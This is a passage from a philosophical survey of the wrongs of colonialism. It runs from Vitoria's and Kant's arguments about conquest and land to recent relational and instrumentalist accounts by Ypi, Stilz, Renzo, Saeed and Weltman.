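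Vitoria derives a title to rule from the right to travel in several steps. If the Indians refuse the Spaniards these rights, the Spaniards must first reason with them. If the Indians then use force, the Spaniards may defend themselves and build forts. If the Spaniards cannot be safe any other way, they may seize cities. If the Indians persist after the Spaniards have done everything to prove their peaceful intentions, the Spaniards may treat them as enemies, take their goods and depose their lords. But Vitoria grants that the Indians may very reasonably fear strangely dressed armed men who are much stronger than they are. If they attack out of fear, they are innocent, and the Spaniards may only defend themselves, doing as little damage as they can.

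Under Vitoria's remaining titles, Christians may preach in Indian lands, and if rulers stop them or persecute converts, Spain may make war and install new rulers. Once a large part of a people has become Christian, the pope may give them a Christian prince, even if threats produced the conversions. Spain may act to stop human sacrifice and cannibalism, even if the victims do not want to be rescued. A people may freely choose the Spanish king as its sovereign. Spain may also help an Indian ally in a just war and share the spoils, as it was said to have done with the Tlaxcalans against the Mexicans.

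None of these titles rests on better use. In his next lecture, on the law of war, Vitoria says that the only just cause for starting a war is a wrong received, and that a slight wrong is not enough. By this standard, a people's bad farming cannot justify a war against them, because it wrongs nobody.

But a conqueror who could not claim better use could still claim one of the seven grounds for war that Vitoria accepted. In a 1996 article, and at greater length in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, the legal scholar Antony Anghie argues that colonialism was central to the making of international law. In his account, jurists repeatedly described one culture as universal and another as backward, then devised legal techniques for closing the gap between them. As ICT, a news outlet that covers Indigenous affairs, summarizes his reading, Vitoria took idealized Spanish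 practices, called them universally binding and held the Indians to them. A people that treats strangers by its own customs will eventually break such rules, and each breach supplies a cause for war, so conquest can again be justified, this time as the enforcement of rights. *Vitoria's On the Indians, Legal Subjectivity and the Right to Travel* makes a related criticism, that Vitoria gave Christian Europeans full legal standing and the right to travel the world, but gave Native Americans only partial standing.

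Vitoria has had many defenders. Mantilla describes a line of Spanish scholars who, from the 1910s, honoured him as the founder of a just international law, and the American jurist James Brown Scott spread the same view in English. Mantilla proposes judging Vitoria by whether he considered the interests of Indigenous nations as well as Spain's. Some historians also object to Anghie's method because they think he takes a sixteenth-century text out of its time. Orford (2012), in *The Past as Law or History*, replies that historians may confine concepts to their own period, but international lawyers have to study how concepts move across time, because an old text can still be a source of obligations today.

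On the right to travel, the text supports the defenders. Vitoria's qualification about the fear of armed strangers would have ruled out most of the early wars, because that fear was present at nearly every first landing. He also points out that the Portuguese made large profits by trading with similar peoples without subjecting them, so Spain did not need an empire to get rich. The religious titles are much harder to defend. Christ's command to preach was addressed to Christians, so it gives Indian priests no matching right to preach in Seville. And a rule that lets the pope depose a people's rulers after conversions made by threats allows Christians to benefit from their own wrong. Vitoria feared that the Spaniards had gone beyond what law allowed, but he had "no doubt" that they had needed to use force. He concluded that because so many people had already converted, the king could not lawfully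 stop governing the country altogether.

### Rule for the benefit of the ruled

After the seven titles Vitoria adds an eighth, which he says he dares not affirm but does not entirely condemn. If the Indians really were unfit to run a lawful state, Spain might govern them in their own interest, appointing governors for their towns and even giving them new lords. He compares their situation to that of a country where all the adults have died, leaving only children. A neighbouring king could rightly take charge of them until they grew up, and charity might even oblige him to.

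The argument from children leaves a gap, because it protects a ward's property but lets a guardian govern him. Vitoria requires the Spaniards to act for the welfare of the Indians "and not merely for the profit of the Spaniards", and he warns that all the danger to their souls lies in this condition. The word "merely" lets the guardian take some profit, but Vitoria does not say how much, or who would decide when the Indians no longer needed a guardian. John Stuart Mill later attached a similar condition to despotic rule over "barbarians".

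After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former colonies of the defeated powers under mandates, which made other states responsible for governing them. In a passage that Cochrane quotes in his notes on *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, Anghie writes that jurists presented the mandates as a development of Vitoria's view that the Indians were wards whom Spain must govern in their own interests.

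Anghie came to the subject through one of these mandates. Australia administered the Pacific island of Nauru on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, first under the League and then as a United Nations trust territory. Soon after taking control, it began mining the island's phosphate despite the Nauruans' opposition, and the mining did massive damage to their land. After independence, Nauru asked the three governments to pay for the damage, but they consistently denied responsibility. In Vitoria's account of wardship, the guardian never owns the ward's estate, so a guardian who stripped it for his own profit would be stealing from the ward.

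## Kant: a better outcome does not license taking by force

Vitoria had left open several grounds for conquest, including the right to travel and trade and the guardianship of a less capable people. Immanuel Kant, who taught philosophy in Königsberg, Prussia, rejected these two. He did so first in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states might end war, and then in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), which W. Hastie translated into English as *The Science of Right*.

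Kant defines right as the conditions under which each person's free choices can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. A merchant's purchase is rightful if his free choice is compatible with the seller's, regardless of whether he profits. Likewise, when someone takes land to farm it more productively, the bigger harvest is a profit for him or the world, but it does not show that the holders were free to refuse him.

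Kant is nearly as strict about need. Grotius and Vitoria excused a starving man who takes bread. Kant holds that a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another off a plank still does wrong, though the law cannot sensibly punish him, because no punishment could frighten him more than drowning. On this view, the need of Vattel's cramped Europeans gave them no right to American land. At most they could ask for refuge, which Kant lets a people refuse only if refusal will not destroy the stranger.

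### Owning land without tilling it

Kant argues in §15 that people need not build on, farm or drain land to acquire it. Labour is only a sign that someone has taken possession, and other signs take less effort. Ferguson and Veneziani's signalled claim closely resembles this idea. Anyone who works ground that already belongs to someone else loses his labour to the owner. Kant suspects that people who think otherwise are imagining the land as a person who owes something to whoever worked on it.

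Kant also allows peoples to own land together and to leave it idle. He writes that in Mongolia the soil belongs to the whole people, so anyone may leave his baggage on it or recover a runaway horse. Two states may keep an unused strip of land between them as neutral ground, and it then belongs to both.

Kant's rule about how far possession reaches is less helpful to the holders. Their possession extends as far as they can defend it, which on a coast means the range of a cannon. Few Indigenous peoples could have held much against European artillery. But the rule covers how much a first occupant can acquire, and in the same section Kant condemns newcomers who exploit their superiority over a people "without regard to their first possession". The rule still leaves unclear how much of a wide hunting range a small band could have acquired.

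Kant then asks whether a people may resist neighbours who try to impose their own way of using land. He answers "Certainly", because peoples who stay within their own boundaries may live there as they please. Translations differ on who imposes on whom, but the principle protects both sides in either version. In Hastie's, hunters impose on herders, or herders on farmers. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld (2014), in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism*, quotes a later translation in which hunters resist herders and farmers, which is the colonial case.

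### Force, fraud and the empty continent

Still in §15, Kant asks whether Europeans who settle near American Indians, the "Hottentots" of southern Africa or the people of New Holland, now Australia, may use force to bring them under a common law. He also asks whether the settlers may found colonies by "deceptive purchase", which he considers hardly better than force. He makes a strong case on their behalf, that nature seems to abhor a vacuum and that great regions, now splendidly populated, might otherwise have stayed without civilized inhabitants for ever.

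Kant rejects taking land by force. He calls the argument for it a "flimsy veil of injustice" because it lets a good end justify any means. This is an objection to premise 3, so he does not need to challenge the colonizers' facts, and he does not dispute their prediction.

In §62, Kant argues that anyone may visit any region of the earth and offer to deal with its people, but needs a special contract to live on their territory. Newcomers may settle without consent only if they stay so far away that neither side interferes with the other's use of land. Herders and hunters live off large open tracts, so settlement near them may never take place by force, "but only by contract". The contract must not take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance about giving up land.

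That last condition is demanding because, as the philosopher Katrin Flikschuh (2017) points out in *Kant's Nomads*, a people may have no notion of land as something one can own and hand over. She concludes that that people's own conventions must then govern. If they accept gifts and let strangers camp by the river, they have not sold the land, even if they have put their mark on a contract. An honest buyer has to make sure they understand what he means by a sale.

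In §62, Kant answers the usual excuses for settling land without consent. Colonizers said that they were civilizing crude peoples, or that Europe could send its criminals to New Holland, where they or their descendants might improve. Kant replies that such purposes cannot wash away "the stain of injustice" in the means.

Kant's right to visit, unlike Vitoria's right to travel, gives a rejected trader no cause for war. Kant allows a people to refuse trade as long as it does not treat the visitor as an enemy. He thought China wise to let European traders approach but not enter, and Japan wise to admit only the Dutch and keep them apart from the inhabitants. He wrote that Europeans had treated land in America, Africa and the Spice Islands as ownerless because "they counted the inhabitants as nothing".

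Kant considers a further objection, that if everyone had been so scrupulous about using force to found a legal order, the whole earth might still be lawless. He answers that revolutionaries reason the same way when they commit one injustice so that justice can flourish afterwards. This answer will persuade only readers who share his view that a people may never overthrow even a bad constitution by force. That view has an ugly consequence in the colonies, where, as Kleingeld notes, Kant also denies any right to overthrow an existing colonial government. A reader who accepts some revolutions can still reply that revolutionaries attack a government that already rules them, while colonizers attack people who have no power over them and may have done them no harm.

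### The duty to live under a common law

Kant's own theory seems to give colonizers a better argument than any of these. He held that people who live side by side without a common law have a duty to create one, and that each may force the others to join.

The duty follows from what it means to own something. If I claim a field, I put everyone else under an obligation to keep off it. But no one's will alone has the authority to bind others. That takes a will that includes all of us, which can make law only in a state. Until a state exists, Kant says, all acquisition is provisional. In *Perpetual Peace* he adds that a neighbour who lives outside any law threatens me even if he has done nothing. I may therefore make him either join me under a common law or move away.

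A colonizer could argue that because the Indians have no state and live next to his settlement, he may force them to submit or leave. Kant plainly rejects this argument, but he does not fully explain how his general rule allows him to reject it.

One explanation is that Kant objects only to bad motives. On this reading, colonizers who want land may not use the duty as a pretext, but those who sincerely want to establish law may use force. The wording of §15 gives this reading some support, because Kant ends by repudiating a way of acquiring land. But he had just asked whether settlers may use force intending to found a civil union. The lawless-earth objection in §62 is also about founding law, and he rejects it without making an exception for sincere founders. Flikschuh considers the bad-motives reading and rejects it.

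Kant's wording suggests a second explanation. In §15 he writes of settlers brought near another people by neither nature nor chance "but merely our own will". In the passage that Flikschuh quotes, the duty holds for those who cannot avoid living side by side. Europeans could have avoided it by staying at home, and if one of two neighbours has to move away, it should be the one who has just arrived. This explanation works well for a first landing but less well two generations later, when settlers born in the colony have never chosen their neighbours. Flikschuh also doubts that anyone can avoid other people for ever on Kant's round and finite earth.

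Kant's treatment of states offers another answer. He argues in *Perpetual Peace* that states have "outgrown compulsion" from others because they already have a legal constitution inside their borders. That would protect the Inca Empire and any other people with settled laws. But he thought the peoples he called savages formed tribes, not states. He may have been wrong about many of them, but their protection would then depend on the facts, as Vitoria's case for Indian self-government did.

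Flikschuh's own solution has two parts. She argues first that the duty to form a state arises only for people who claim property, because Kant derives it by showing a claimant what his own claim presupposes. Nomads use land without claiming it against one another, so they have no such duty among themselves. She concedes that critics may find it odd that a duty established by reason alone binds only some people. A greater problem is that Kant credits these peoples with possession. He speaks of their "first possession" and of Mongolian soil as the people's own. Many hunting peoples also defended their territory against outsiders. It would be perverse if a people, by claiming its land, gave settlers a right to force it into a state.

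Flikschuh's second argument is that settlers do not meet nomads in a state of nature. Settlers sail under the flag of a mother country and claim its protection, so they are already subject to public law, including the part that governs dealings with foreigners. This fits the colonies Kant had in mind. Yet he describes states themselves as living in a lawless condition towards one another, so belonging to a state at home may not take settlers out of that condition abroad. Flikschuh grants that refugees, or colonists who have renounced their mother country, may be a different case. She thinks Kant should have condemned the former American colonists for founding a state that excluded the Indigenous peoples around them.

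None of these explanations covers every case, but even if the duty did apply, it would license much less than colonizers wanted. Kant lets me compel a neighbour to enter a legal order with me, but I must obey its laws too. He holds that nobody may bind another person to more than that person could bind him to in return. He defines a colony as having its own laws and territory but being under the executive power of another state. He denies that a victor may reduce a defeated people to that condition, and Kleingeld argues that it conflicts with his ideal of citizens who make their own laws. Settlers who invoked the duty against the Iroquois would therefore have had to accept them as fellow lawmakers. They could not have taken the land first, because Kant insists that provisional acquisition is "real acquisition". Ypi builds her own account of colonial wrongs on this demand for equal terms.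 That demand does not rule out forcing a people into a union of equals, so Kant's position on that point remains unsettled.

### Kant's earlier defence of colonial rule

Kleingeld finds that Kant endorsed European colonial rule until the early 1790s and justified it by ranking the races. In lectures he probably gave in 1782, he told students that India would be happier under a European sovereign. In his own notes from that decade, he wrote that Native Americans and Africans cannot govern themselves and so serve only as slaves. Some of this evidence comes from students' notes, but in an article he published in 1788, Kant also called Native Americans too weak for hard labour and too indifferent for industry, and placed them below every other race.

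Kant's remarks on the Caribbean sugar islands show the change. In 1792 he was still teaching that the number of slaves was the proper measure of an island's wealth. Three years later he called the islands the home of the cruellest slavery and said that their only real use was to train sailors for European wars. Kleingeld also cites his drafts for the essay, in which he condemned the slave trade and the practice of treating inhabited land as ownerless and seizing it. Kant never explained why he changed his mind. Kleingeld suggests several possible causes, including his work on political philosophy, the French Revolution and the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti.

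The philosopher Robert Bernasconi doubts that Kant gave up his racism. He points out that Kant had already called the slave trade morally reprehensible in a 1792 lecture, when by Kleingeld's own account he still ranked the races. He also notes that Kant let publishers reprint his essays on race in the late 1790s. Kleingeld replies that in the same lecture Kant went on to call the slaves' fate "tolerable", a qualification he later dropped. She adds that an author who reprints old work need not still believe all of it, and that Kant left the ranking out of his published *Anthropology* (1798), although he had taught it every year in the lectures on which the book was based. Her evidence that Kant changed his mind is strong on colonialism but weaker on race, where she has to rely partly on his silence. In 1795 Kant still wrote of the contempt "we" feel for savages attached to their lawless freedom.

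Inés Valdez (2017), in *It's Not about Race*, explains the change differently, arguing that Kant's main concern in 1795 was the harm that European expansion and rivalry were doing. His remark about sailors and European wars fits her account. His 1797 demand for honest contracts with herders and hunters is harder to explain this way, since it would matter just as much if Europe were at peace.

Scholars also disagree about how far Kant's racism damages his philosophy. Thomas McCarthy thinks it reflects a flaw in Kant's whole conception of reason, which left little room for learning from other cultures. Williams (2014), in *Colonialism in Kant’s Political Philosophy*, sides with Allen Wood, who separates what Kant's principles imply from what Kant accepted. Wood's distinction seems right for the argument about colonies, because that argument does not depend on a ranking of races and readers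 can assess it without knowing anything about Kant.

But the argument protects only people whom the person using it counts as free. Kant grounds the right to freedom in a person's humanity, so it should have covered everyone. Yet in 1788, three years after publishing the principle that nobody may treat a human being merely as a means, he cited with approval a pamphlet against the abolition of slavery.

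## Colonial rule as domination and denial of recognition

Several recent philosophers address Kant's unsettled question about forced unions of equals by locating the wrong of colonialism in the relation between colonizer and colonized. If they are right, a colonizer cannot defend himself by pointing to his harvests or good government, because he still made decisions for people who had no equal say in them. The article *On Relational Injustice* argues that colonialism was wrong even if it brought the colonized more benefit than harm.

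### Equal terms of association

Ypi groups colonialism with apartheid and the oppression of minorities because all three are political associations that deny some members equality and reciprocity in making decisions. Colonialism differs from the other two because it joins peoples from separate territories. She thinks this difference helps us identify a colony but doesn't help explain why colonial rule is wrong.

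On Ypi's account, two peoples who meet for the first time must refrain from hostility, deal with each other as equals and set up an association with fair rules, however loose. A colonizer can break these requirements at the start, by imposing the association, or later, by running it on unequal terms. Most colonizers did both, but Ypi thinks imposing the association is wrong even without unequal terms. She compares it to a forced marriage. Parents marry their daughter to a drunk, regret it, and force her to leave him for a richer and more sophisticated man. The second husband is better, but she has again had no say. By the same reasoning, a colonizer who would farm and rule better still wrongs a people with poor farms and a bad ruler by imposing himself on it.

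This also answers the question Kant left open. Since peoples have a duty to associate, residents who turn down a fair offer may be acting wrongly. But if Lina refuses to discuss terms with Susan, Susan still may not assault her to make her talk, because Lina would then no longer be an equal author of whatever they agreed. A union of equals therefore needs the consent of both peoples, and Ypi requires newcomers to seek it in good faith. The Treaty of Waitangi, which Britain and Māori chiefs signed in 1840, does not meet this requirement. In the English text the chiefs ceded "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty", while the Māori text promised them the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship". Cultural distance alone does not explain this failure, since, as Ypi points out, William Penn's settlers learned the customs of the Lenape and Susquehannock well enough to negotiate with them.

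On this account, independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for ending the wrong of colonialism. Ypi thinks some former French colonies in Africa still depend on France in almost every respect. She finds no current injustice in Guadeloupe and Martinique, whose people are French citizens and send representatives to both houses of the French parliament.

### Institutions a people can call its own

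Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, doubts that equal citizenship is enough. She imagines that in 2011 France overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave every Libyan a vote equal to any other French citizen's. The annexation still seems wrong to her, even if a joint referendum had approved it, because the French would have outvoted the Libyans. A right to vote does not settle which group a person should be voting in. Many people in Ireland and Algeria still wanted independence, even though Ireland elected members to the British Parliament from 1801 until it became independent in 1922, and France gave full citizenship to all adult Algerians in the 1950s.

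Stilz explains this by people's interest in being "makers" of their institutions as well as beneficiaries. A state lasts because its citizens obey its laws, pay taxes and cooperate with officials, each expecting the others to do their part. If they do this willingly, they are sustaining a shared project, and they will mind if an equally just foreign government replaces their state. Albert Einstein reportedly would not have minded, since he compared his allegiance to his dealings with a life insurance company. Stilz believes most people are different, though she admits this is an empirical question. On her view, a state's rule is legitimate if it protects basic rights and a wide majority of its people affirm their membership in it. People whom a colonizer has oppressed may be unable to affirm their membership even after it reforms, just as the wife of a recovered alcoholic may reasonably still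 want to leave him.

This fits India, Ireland and Algeria well. Less comfortably, it also allows a conqueror's position to improve with time. Stilz's example is Hawaii, where American planters overthrew the queen in 1893 and 93 per cent of voters later approved statehood. But Native Hawaiians were by then a minority, and the ballot did not offer independence. Stilz allows a persistently alienated minority to claim its own institutions, but only if it is concentrated in one territory. Settlers can therefore destroy a people's claim by scattering them and then outnumbering them.

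She also accepts temporary foreign rule over a people that could not yet protect its members' basic rights. The colonizer may not make that judgment, and ideally an impartial international body would. Ypi is stricter, granting for the sake of argument that such rule might sometimes be necessary but saying it would be just as colonial, and so just as wrong.

### Whose decisions are they?

Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, objects that an account based on forced association covers too much. It would also cover Russia forcing Crimea into its federation in 2014, which he regards as annexation, a different wrong. He compares annexation to a coma, in which a person cannot decide anything, because the annexed community stops existing as something that can make decisions. Colonization is more like hypnosis, in which a person still acts but is not the author of her conduct, because the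 hypnotist has determined what she will do. A colonized community goes on existing, and its members pay taxes and work with local officials, but the colonizer controls what it decides.

Renzo applies this even to the mildest kind of colonial government. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities under traditional leaders, hoping that the inhabitants would eventually take part in governing the country. Even if his plan had worked, Britain would still have partly decided the laws. The colonizer also claims legal authority for this control. A foreign power that bribes a country's ministers may shape its laws just as much, but the country keeps its right to object, which a colony lacks under colonial law. A colony also cannot sign treaties.

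Colonizers could also control what the colonized wanted. In the late nineteenth century, France offered citizenship to Africans who converted to Christianity and adopted French customs, so those who gained a say had first learned to think like the French. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined the Algerian independence movement, described a more brutal method at a French camp in Berrouaghia. The captors made prisoners shout for hours that they did not belong to the movement, and rewarded them with food or a pause in the torture.

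Algeria is an awkward case for Renzo's distinction because France annexed it, yet it was still plainly a colony. Saeed (2024) raises this objection in *So, what's wrong with colonialism?* and adds that France absorbed the land but excluded its population. Renzo can reply that he meant only to describe colonialism's central features and expected borderline cases. But his account also fits badly wherever settlers drove a people away instead of governing them, and the better-use argument was made on behalf of such settlers.

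### Whom does colonial rule wrong?

Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, tests Ypi's account with a hypothetical case in which Sweden peacefully takes over Canada, everyone has equal rights, and Sweden governs reasonably justly. If the takeover is wrong, it must wrong somebody, but Valentini argues that it wrongs neither the individual Canadians nor Canada as a group.

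If Sweden ruled Canada, the lack of each Canadian's consent would not explain why that rule was wrong, because hardly any Swede has consented to the Swedish government either, and a violent man does not consent to the police officer who stops him. Requiring only that people endorse their membership does not solve the problem, since Sweden would then count as a colonial power at home if even a few Swedes were anarchists.

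The victim might instead be Canada itself, as an agent with its own will. Valentini holds that groups matter only because of what they do for their members. Otherwise, it would be wrong to take over a tyranny without its consent, even if its subjects longed for the change. She could protect only reasonably just groups, but that would probably exclude many colonized societies, as well as their colonizers. She concludes that colonialism was abhorrent for countless reasons but has no procedural wrong of its own.

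Van Wietmarschen (2018), in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, calls this a false dilemma. He argues that the colonizer stands in an unequal relation to the people it rules as a plurality, meaning all of them taken together. We talk about people in this way when we say that neighbours have surrounded a house. No single neighbour surrounds it, and we need not imagine a separate entity, the neighbourhood, that does. He acknowledges that his answer raises new questions, and an obvious one is why Sweden's anarchists are not also a colonized plurality.

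Stilz replies that the anarchists, like everyone else, have a duty to support some reasonably just state, and that people who are scattered across a country and reject every state cannot form one. The Canadians already have a reasonably just state. Renzo adds that the wrong to a group can simply be a wrong to its members. An outsider who forces a couple to raise their children in the way the husband prefers still wrongs the husband, who wanted to decide with his wife. Canadians who voted against their government can have the same complaint against Sweden.

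Together these replies deal with the dilemma, but they do not answer Valentini's remark about unjust societies, since Stilz and Renzo both protect only communities that meet some standard of justice. Ypi does not set this condition, because she thinks that people whose own rulers have silenced them suffer a second wrong when a foreigner silences them again. That seems right if the foreigner has not asked them, but it is less obvious if they have begged him to come.

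### Plans the residents had already made

Ypi argues that residents' use of their land has no independent weight until a fair association exists. She compares it to a friend's liking for red clothes, which a considerate person remembers when buying a present without believing that red is the only colour worth wearing. The philosopher Cara Nine objects that this leaves residents unprotected against newcomers. In her example, which Weltman retells in *Colonialism, Injustices of the Past, and the Hole in Nine*, Val and Adrien have agreed to build a cinema on a plot of land. A newcomer arrives, and since they must now treat him as an equal, he can reopen the agreement and perhaps stop the cinema. A large body of settlers could undo a people's whole pattern of land use in the same way. Nine would therefore give independent weight to the obligations that residents already have to one another.

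Weltman agrees that Ypi's account has this gap, but he thinks Nine's repair creates another problem. If existing associations have moral weight, then so does modern Guatemala, which is a product of Spanish colonization. Nine must say either that time or reparation has remedied the old injustice, or that only just associations have moral weight. The second answer would leave a society with an unremedied injustice open to new colonizers. Weltman, who denies that colonialism is wrong per se, would rather keep the gap, which would allow a starving man to grow potatoes where others are growing peonies.

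His objection works better against states than against promises. Two Guatemalans who have agreed to build a cinema owe each other something, however Spain acquired the country. But Nine's original charge is serious, because it shows how the better-use argument can return after Ypi has excluded it as a reason for imposing rule. Newcomers might join a hunting people on equal terms and then propose in the common assembly that everyone plough the hunting grounds, since wheat would feed more people. The assembly has to consider the proposal, and if the newcomers are numerous they may win, unless the rules give the hunters special protection. Ypi leaves those rules for the parties to settle. The hunters could have refused to join, but on her view they might have done wrong by refusing.

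### Treating adults as wards

Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* that one wrong made the others easier to commit. Colonizers regarded the colonized as incapable of managing their own affairs, and so gave them the status of children or mentally incompetent adults. Agrawal and Buchanan call this the *nonautonomy assumption*. It resembles the guardianship that Vitoria would neither affirm nor condemn. A settler who makes this assumption will take an unploughed meadow as one more sign of his neighbours' incapacity, and will not ask why they left it alone.

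Agrawal and Buchanan also criticize Ypi, Stilz and Renzo for concentrating on politics and so missing the lasting damage that humiliation did to how colonized people saw themselves. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that this changes the subject, because Ypi, Stilz and Renzo ask what would be wrong with even a benign colony, which might involve no humiliation.

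He then describes three colonies that, at least at the start, did not depend on the nonautonomy assumption:

- In Virginia, James I's charter called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages" but let the colonists mint coins for trading with them, so it treated them as people who could bargain.
- In Algeria, France used as its pretext a quarrel over debts in which the Ottoman governor had struck the French consul. A blow from someone the French thought childlike would have been less of an insult.
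- In Korea, Japan wanted to secure its surroundings and raise its international standing. Its colonial government treated Koreans as potential citizens, over the objections of Japanese settlers who thought them uncivilized.

Virginia is the weakest of these counterexamples. Colonists could think people competent to sell corn but unfit to govern a country, and the king granted land there without asking anyone who lived on it. The Algerian case shows only what the French thought of a governor, who was an Ottoman official. Korea is a better counterexample, because Japan's main reasons for colonising it would have applied however capable it thought the Koreans were. The assumption of incapacity therefore explains much of colonial practice, but it was not present in every colony. The better-use argument does not need it either, since Vattel could have made his complaint about surplus land against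 people he considered fully capable.

### What colonizers did by calling land waste

Recognizing a people takes more than thinking it competent, since someone may think a people clever and still never treat it as having claims he must answer. Saeed thinks colonialism's other wrongs rest on this refusal, which he calls *epistemic injustice*, or wronging people in their capacity as knowers. He begins with two kinds that the philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguished. In one, a listener disbelieves a speaker because of who she is. In the other, a society lacks the shared ideas to make sense of what some of its members experience. Saeed thinks colonizers went further and built their institutions on the premise that the colonized knew nothing worth hearing.

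In its early modern sense, the word "waste" could correctly describe an inhabited hunting ground. The harm came when colonizers concluded that they did not need anyone's permission to take such land. Locke gave English commoners a veto over the enclosure of their waste, but he gave none to the Indians he knew were hunting in American forests. Colonizers who followed him denied the hunters' standing to object, which would have been wrong even if everything they wrote about the land had been true.

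Saeed makes a similar point about *terra nullius*, the legal doctrine that a territory belongs to no one. A government that applied it to inhabited land first had to discount the inhabitants and their laws. Australian courts abandoned the doctrine only in 1992, when they recognised native title in the *Mabo* case. Evidence of gardens or fish traps might have exposed the falsehood earlier, but colonizers had ruled out the witnesses best able to give it.

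Saeed's larger claim, that the killing and land seizures would not have happened so readily without this injustice, is harder to establish. Some of his evidence is weak. He cites Vitoria as writing that the Indians were close to mad, but Vitoria was reporting an argument he declined to endorse. And some colonizers did recognise a people's title enough to seek their signature, but then cheated them, as at Waitangi.

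Recognition also does not always free the people who receive it. In *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014), Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, argues that Canada leaves the colonial relation in place when it recognises Indigenous cultures and negotiates land claims, because the state still decides what to recognise and on what terms. He draws on Fanon's answer to the German philosopher Hegel. In Hegel's story, a master wants his slave to recognise him, which gives the slave some importance. Fanon observed that the colonial master wants only work. Coulthard adds that a settler state wants land, and he urges Indigenous peoples to rebuild their own institutions without waiting for the state's approval.

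*Mabo* supports both sides of this argument. The judges gave Indigenous Australians a title they could enforce against other people, which was worth having, but did not question the Crown's sovereignty over the country. Coulthard's criticism also makes Ypi's verdict on Martinique look hasty, because France drew up the terms of equal membership in the French state, though those terms may be fair.

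### Losing land and losing self-rule

Fanon wrote that for a colonized people the most essential value is "the land which will bring them bread and, above all, dignity". Moore, in *Colonialism and the Taking of Territory*, accepts that domination is part of the wrong of colonialism, but asks whether in some cases the taking of land must be part of it too. *Unsettling the Land*, by Burow, Brock and Dove, quotes the historian Patrick Wolfe, who called settler colonialism a "land-centred project" that aims at eliminating Indigenous societies. A ruler who dominates people needs them to stay and obey, but many settlers would have been content if the inhabitants had gone.

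Saeed answers that taking land cannot be the defining feature of colonialism, because the English colonized Bermuda when it apparently had no inhabitants, and European companies traded for generations before they seized much territory. This is a fair point about definitions, but Bermuda is an equal problem for accounts based on domination or recognition, since the first settlers found nobody there to dominate or refuse to recognize. Renzo avoids the difficulty by treating the taking of territory as a further wrong, which he does not try to explain.

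In the river people example, newcomers settle the river people's unused upland without asking, farm it well and leave the river people's council alone. Ypi can say that the newcomers have imposed a decision on their neighbours, which is wrong unless they were destitute and their neighbours had repeatedly turned them away. She can therefore condemn the way they took the upland, but she does not show, or try to show, that the river people had a right to refuse them the upland.

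Other accounts deal more directly with land. Stilz has argued elsewhere that people who live in a place through no fault of their own may stay there, because they have built their lives around it. Ypi replies that this does not show who should govern the place. That is correct, but it does not undermine Stilz's explanation of why settlers may not drive people from their homes. Moore, as Saeed reports her, similarly holds that taking land upsets expectations that its inhabitants were entitled to form. Guillery (2023), in *Separating the Wrong of Settlement from the Right to Exclude*, tries to explain what is wrong with settlement without giving residents a general right to keep newcomers out. These arguments are strongest for villages, burial grounds and hunting ranges, and weakest for uplands that nobody visits.

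The difference matters most when descendants ask for land back. Ypi would often return it, because giving people what they want may be the best way to make amends, even if they were never entitled to it. She would not insist on returning a sacred site at all costs. But claimants usually say that the land belonged to their people and that settlers stole it. To accept that as their reason, and not merely as evidence of how much they want the land, one needs an account of title as well as domination.

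## The view that colonial rule was wrong only because of how it was done

Theories of title and theories of domination are both meant to explain why even a well-run colony would wrong the people in it. A few philosophers doubt that it would. They think colonialism was wrong only because of the killing, enslavement and exploitation, so a conqueror who avoided these and governed fairly might wrong nobody. Moore (2016), in *Justice and Colonialism*, describes this as the view that colonialism was only "contingently unjust". She attributes it to many older liberals and to Valentini, and rejects it.

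People who hold this view need not think well of any empire. Weltman, who defends it most fully, counts colonial projects among the worst things humans have done to each other. Other writers also judge colonies by their results but conclude that some did more good than harm.

### Weltman's cosmopolitan case

Cosmopolitans hold that moral duties do not stop at borders. If a state may use force to protect people's rights at home, a cosmopolitan seems bound to let it do the same abroad for as long as necessary, which resembles a civilizing mission. Cosmopolitans who favour open borders also seem bound to admit settlers. Kant and Ypi tried to avoid these conclusions by adding principles. Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, accepts that colonialism could be permissible in principle. On his view, *cosmopolitan instrumentalism*, a colony is wrong when its effects are unjust,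 and no actual colony has met a cosmopolitan standard of justice.

Weltman imagines three takings that he thinks would not be clearly wrong. In the first, starving Afghans occupy part of Colorado to grow food, and set up a peaceful democracy that respects everyone's rights. In the second, climate change makes a former British colony uninhabitable, Britain refuses to admit the colony's citizens, and they peacefully seize the Isle of Wight. In the third, an international coalition intervenes in the United States to stop a genocide.

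In all three cases people stand to lose their lives or their homeland. Grotius let a starving man take bread, and Ypi lets destitute newcomers settle if the residents keep turning them away. A reader can therefore accept Weltman's verdicts without agreeing that better government or better farming is enough justification. In his next example, which involves no such emergency, Canada annexes the United States without bloodshed and brings universal health care, better gun laws and fewer unjust wars. Weltman says we could have no objection to this in principle. Many readers will object that nobody asked the Americans whether they wanted it.

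It is also hard to seize an island peacefully from people who have just refused to let you in. They will probably call the police, and the newcomers must then leave or fight. Newcomers can take land without consent and without bloodshed only if the residents give way. These examples give some support to Vittorio Bufacchi's argument against treating colonial violence as merely contingent.

Weltman's argument against Ypi starts from Ypi's distinction between imposing an association and running it on unequal terms. A colonizer could give its new subjects equal votes on the first day, as the United States could have done in Hawaii. The only remaining objection would be to the imposition. Ypi's comparison with a forced marriage also objects to the force, whatever the husband is like. Weltman concludes that Ypi is really relying on a people's right to govern itself, and that cosmopolitans cannot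 accept a right strong enough to rule out every colony. A people with such a right could also turn away immigrants, refuse to pay its share to the world's poor, or secede at a minority's expense. First Nations in Canada, for example, tend to oppose independence for Quebec because they fear they would be worse off there.

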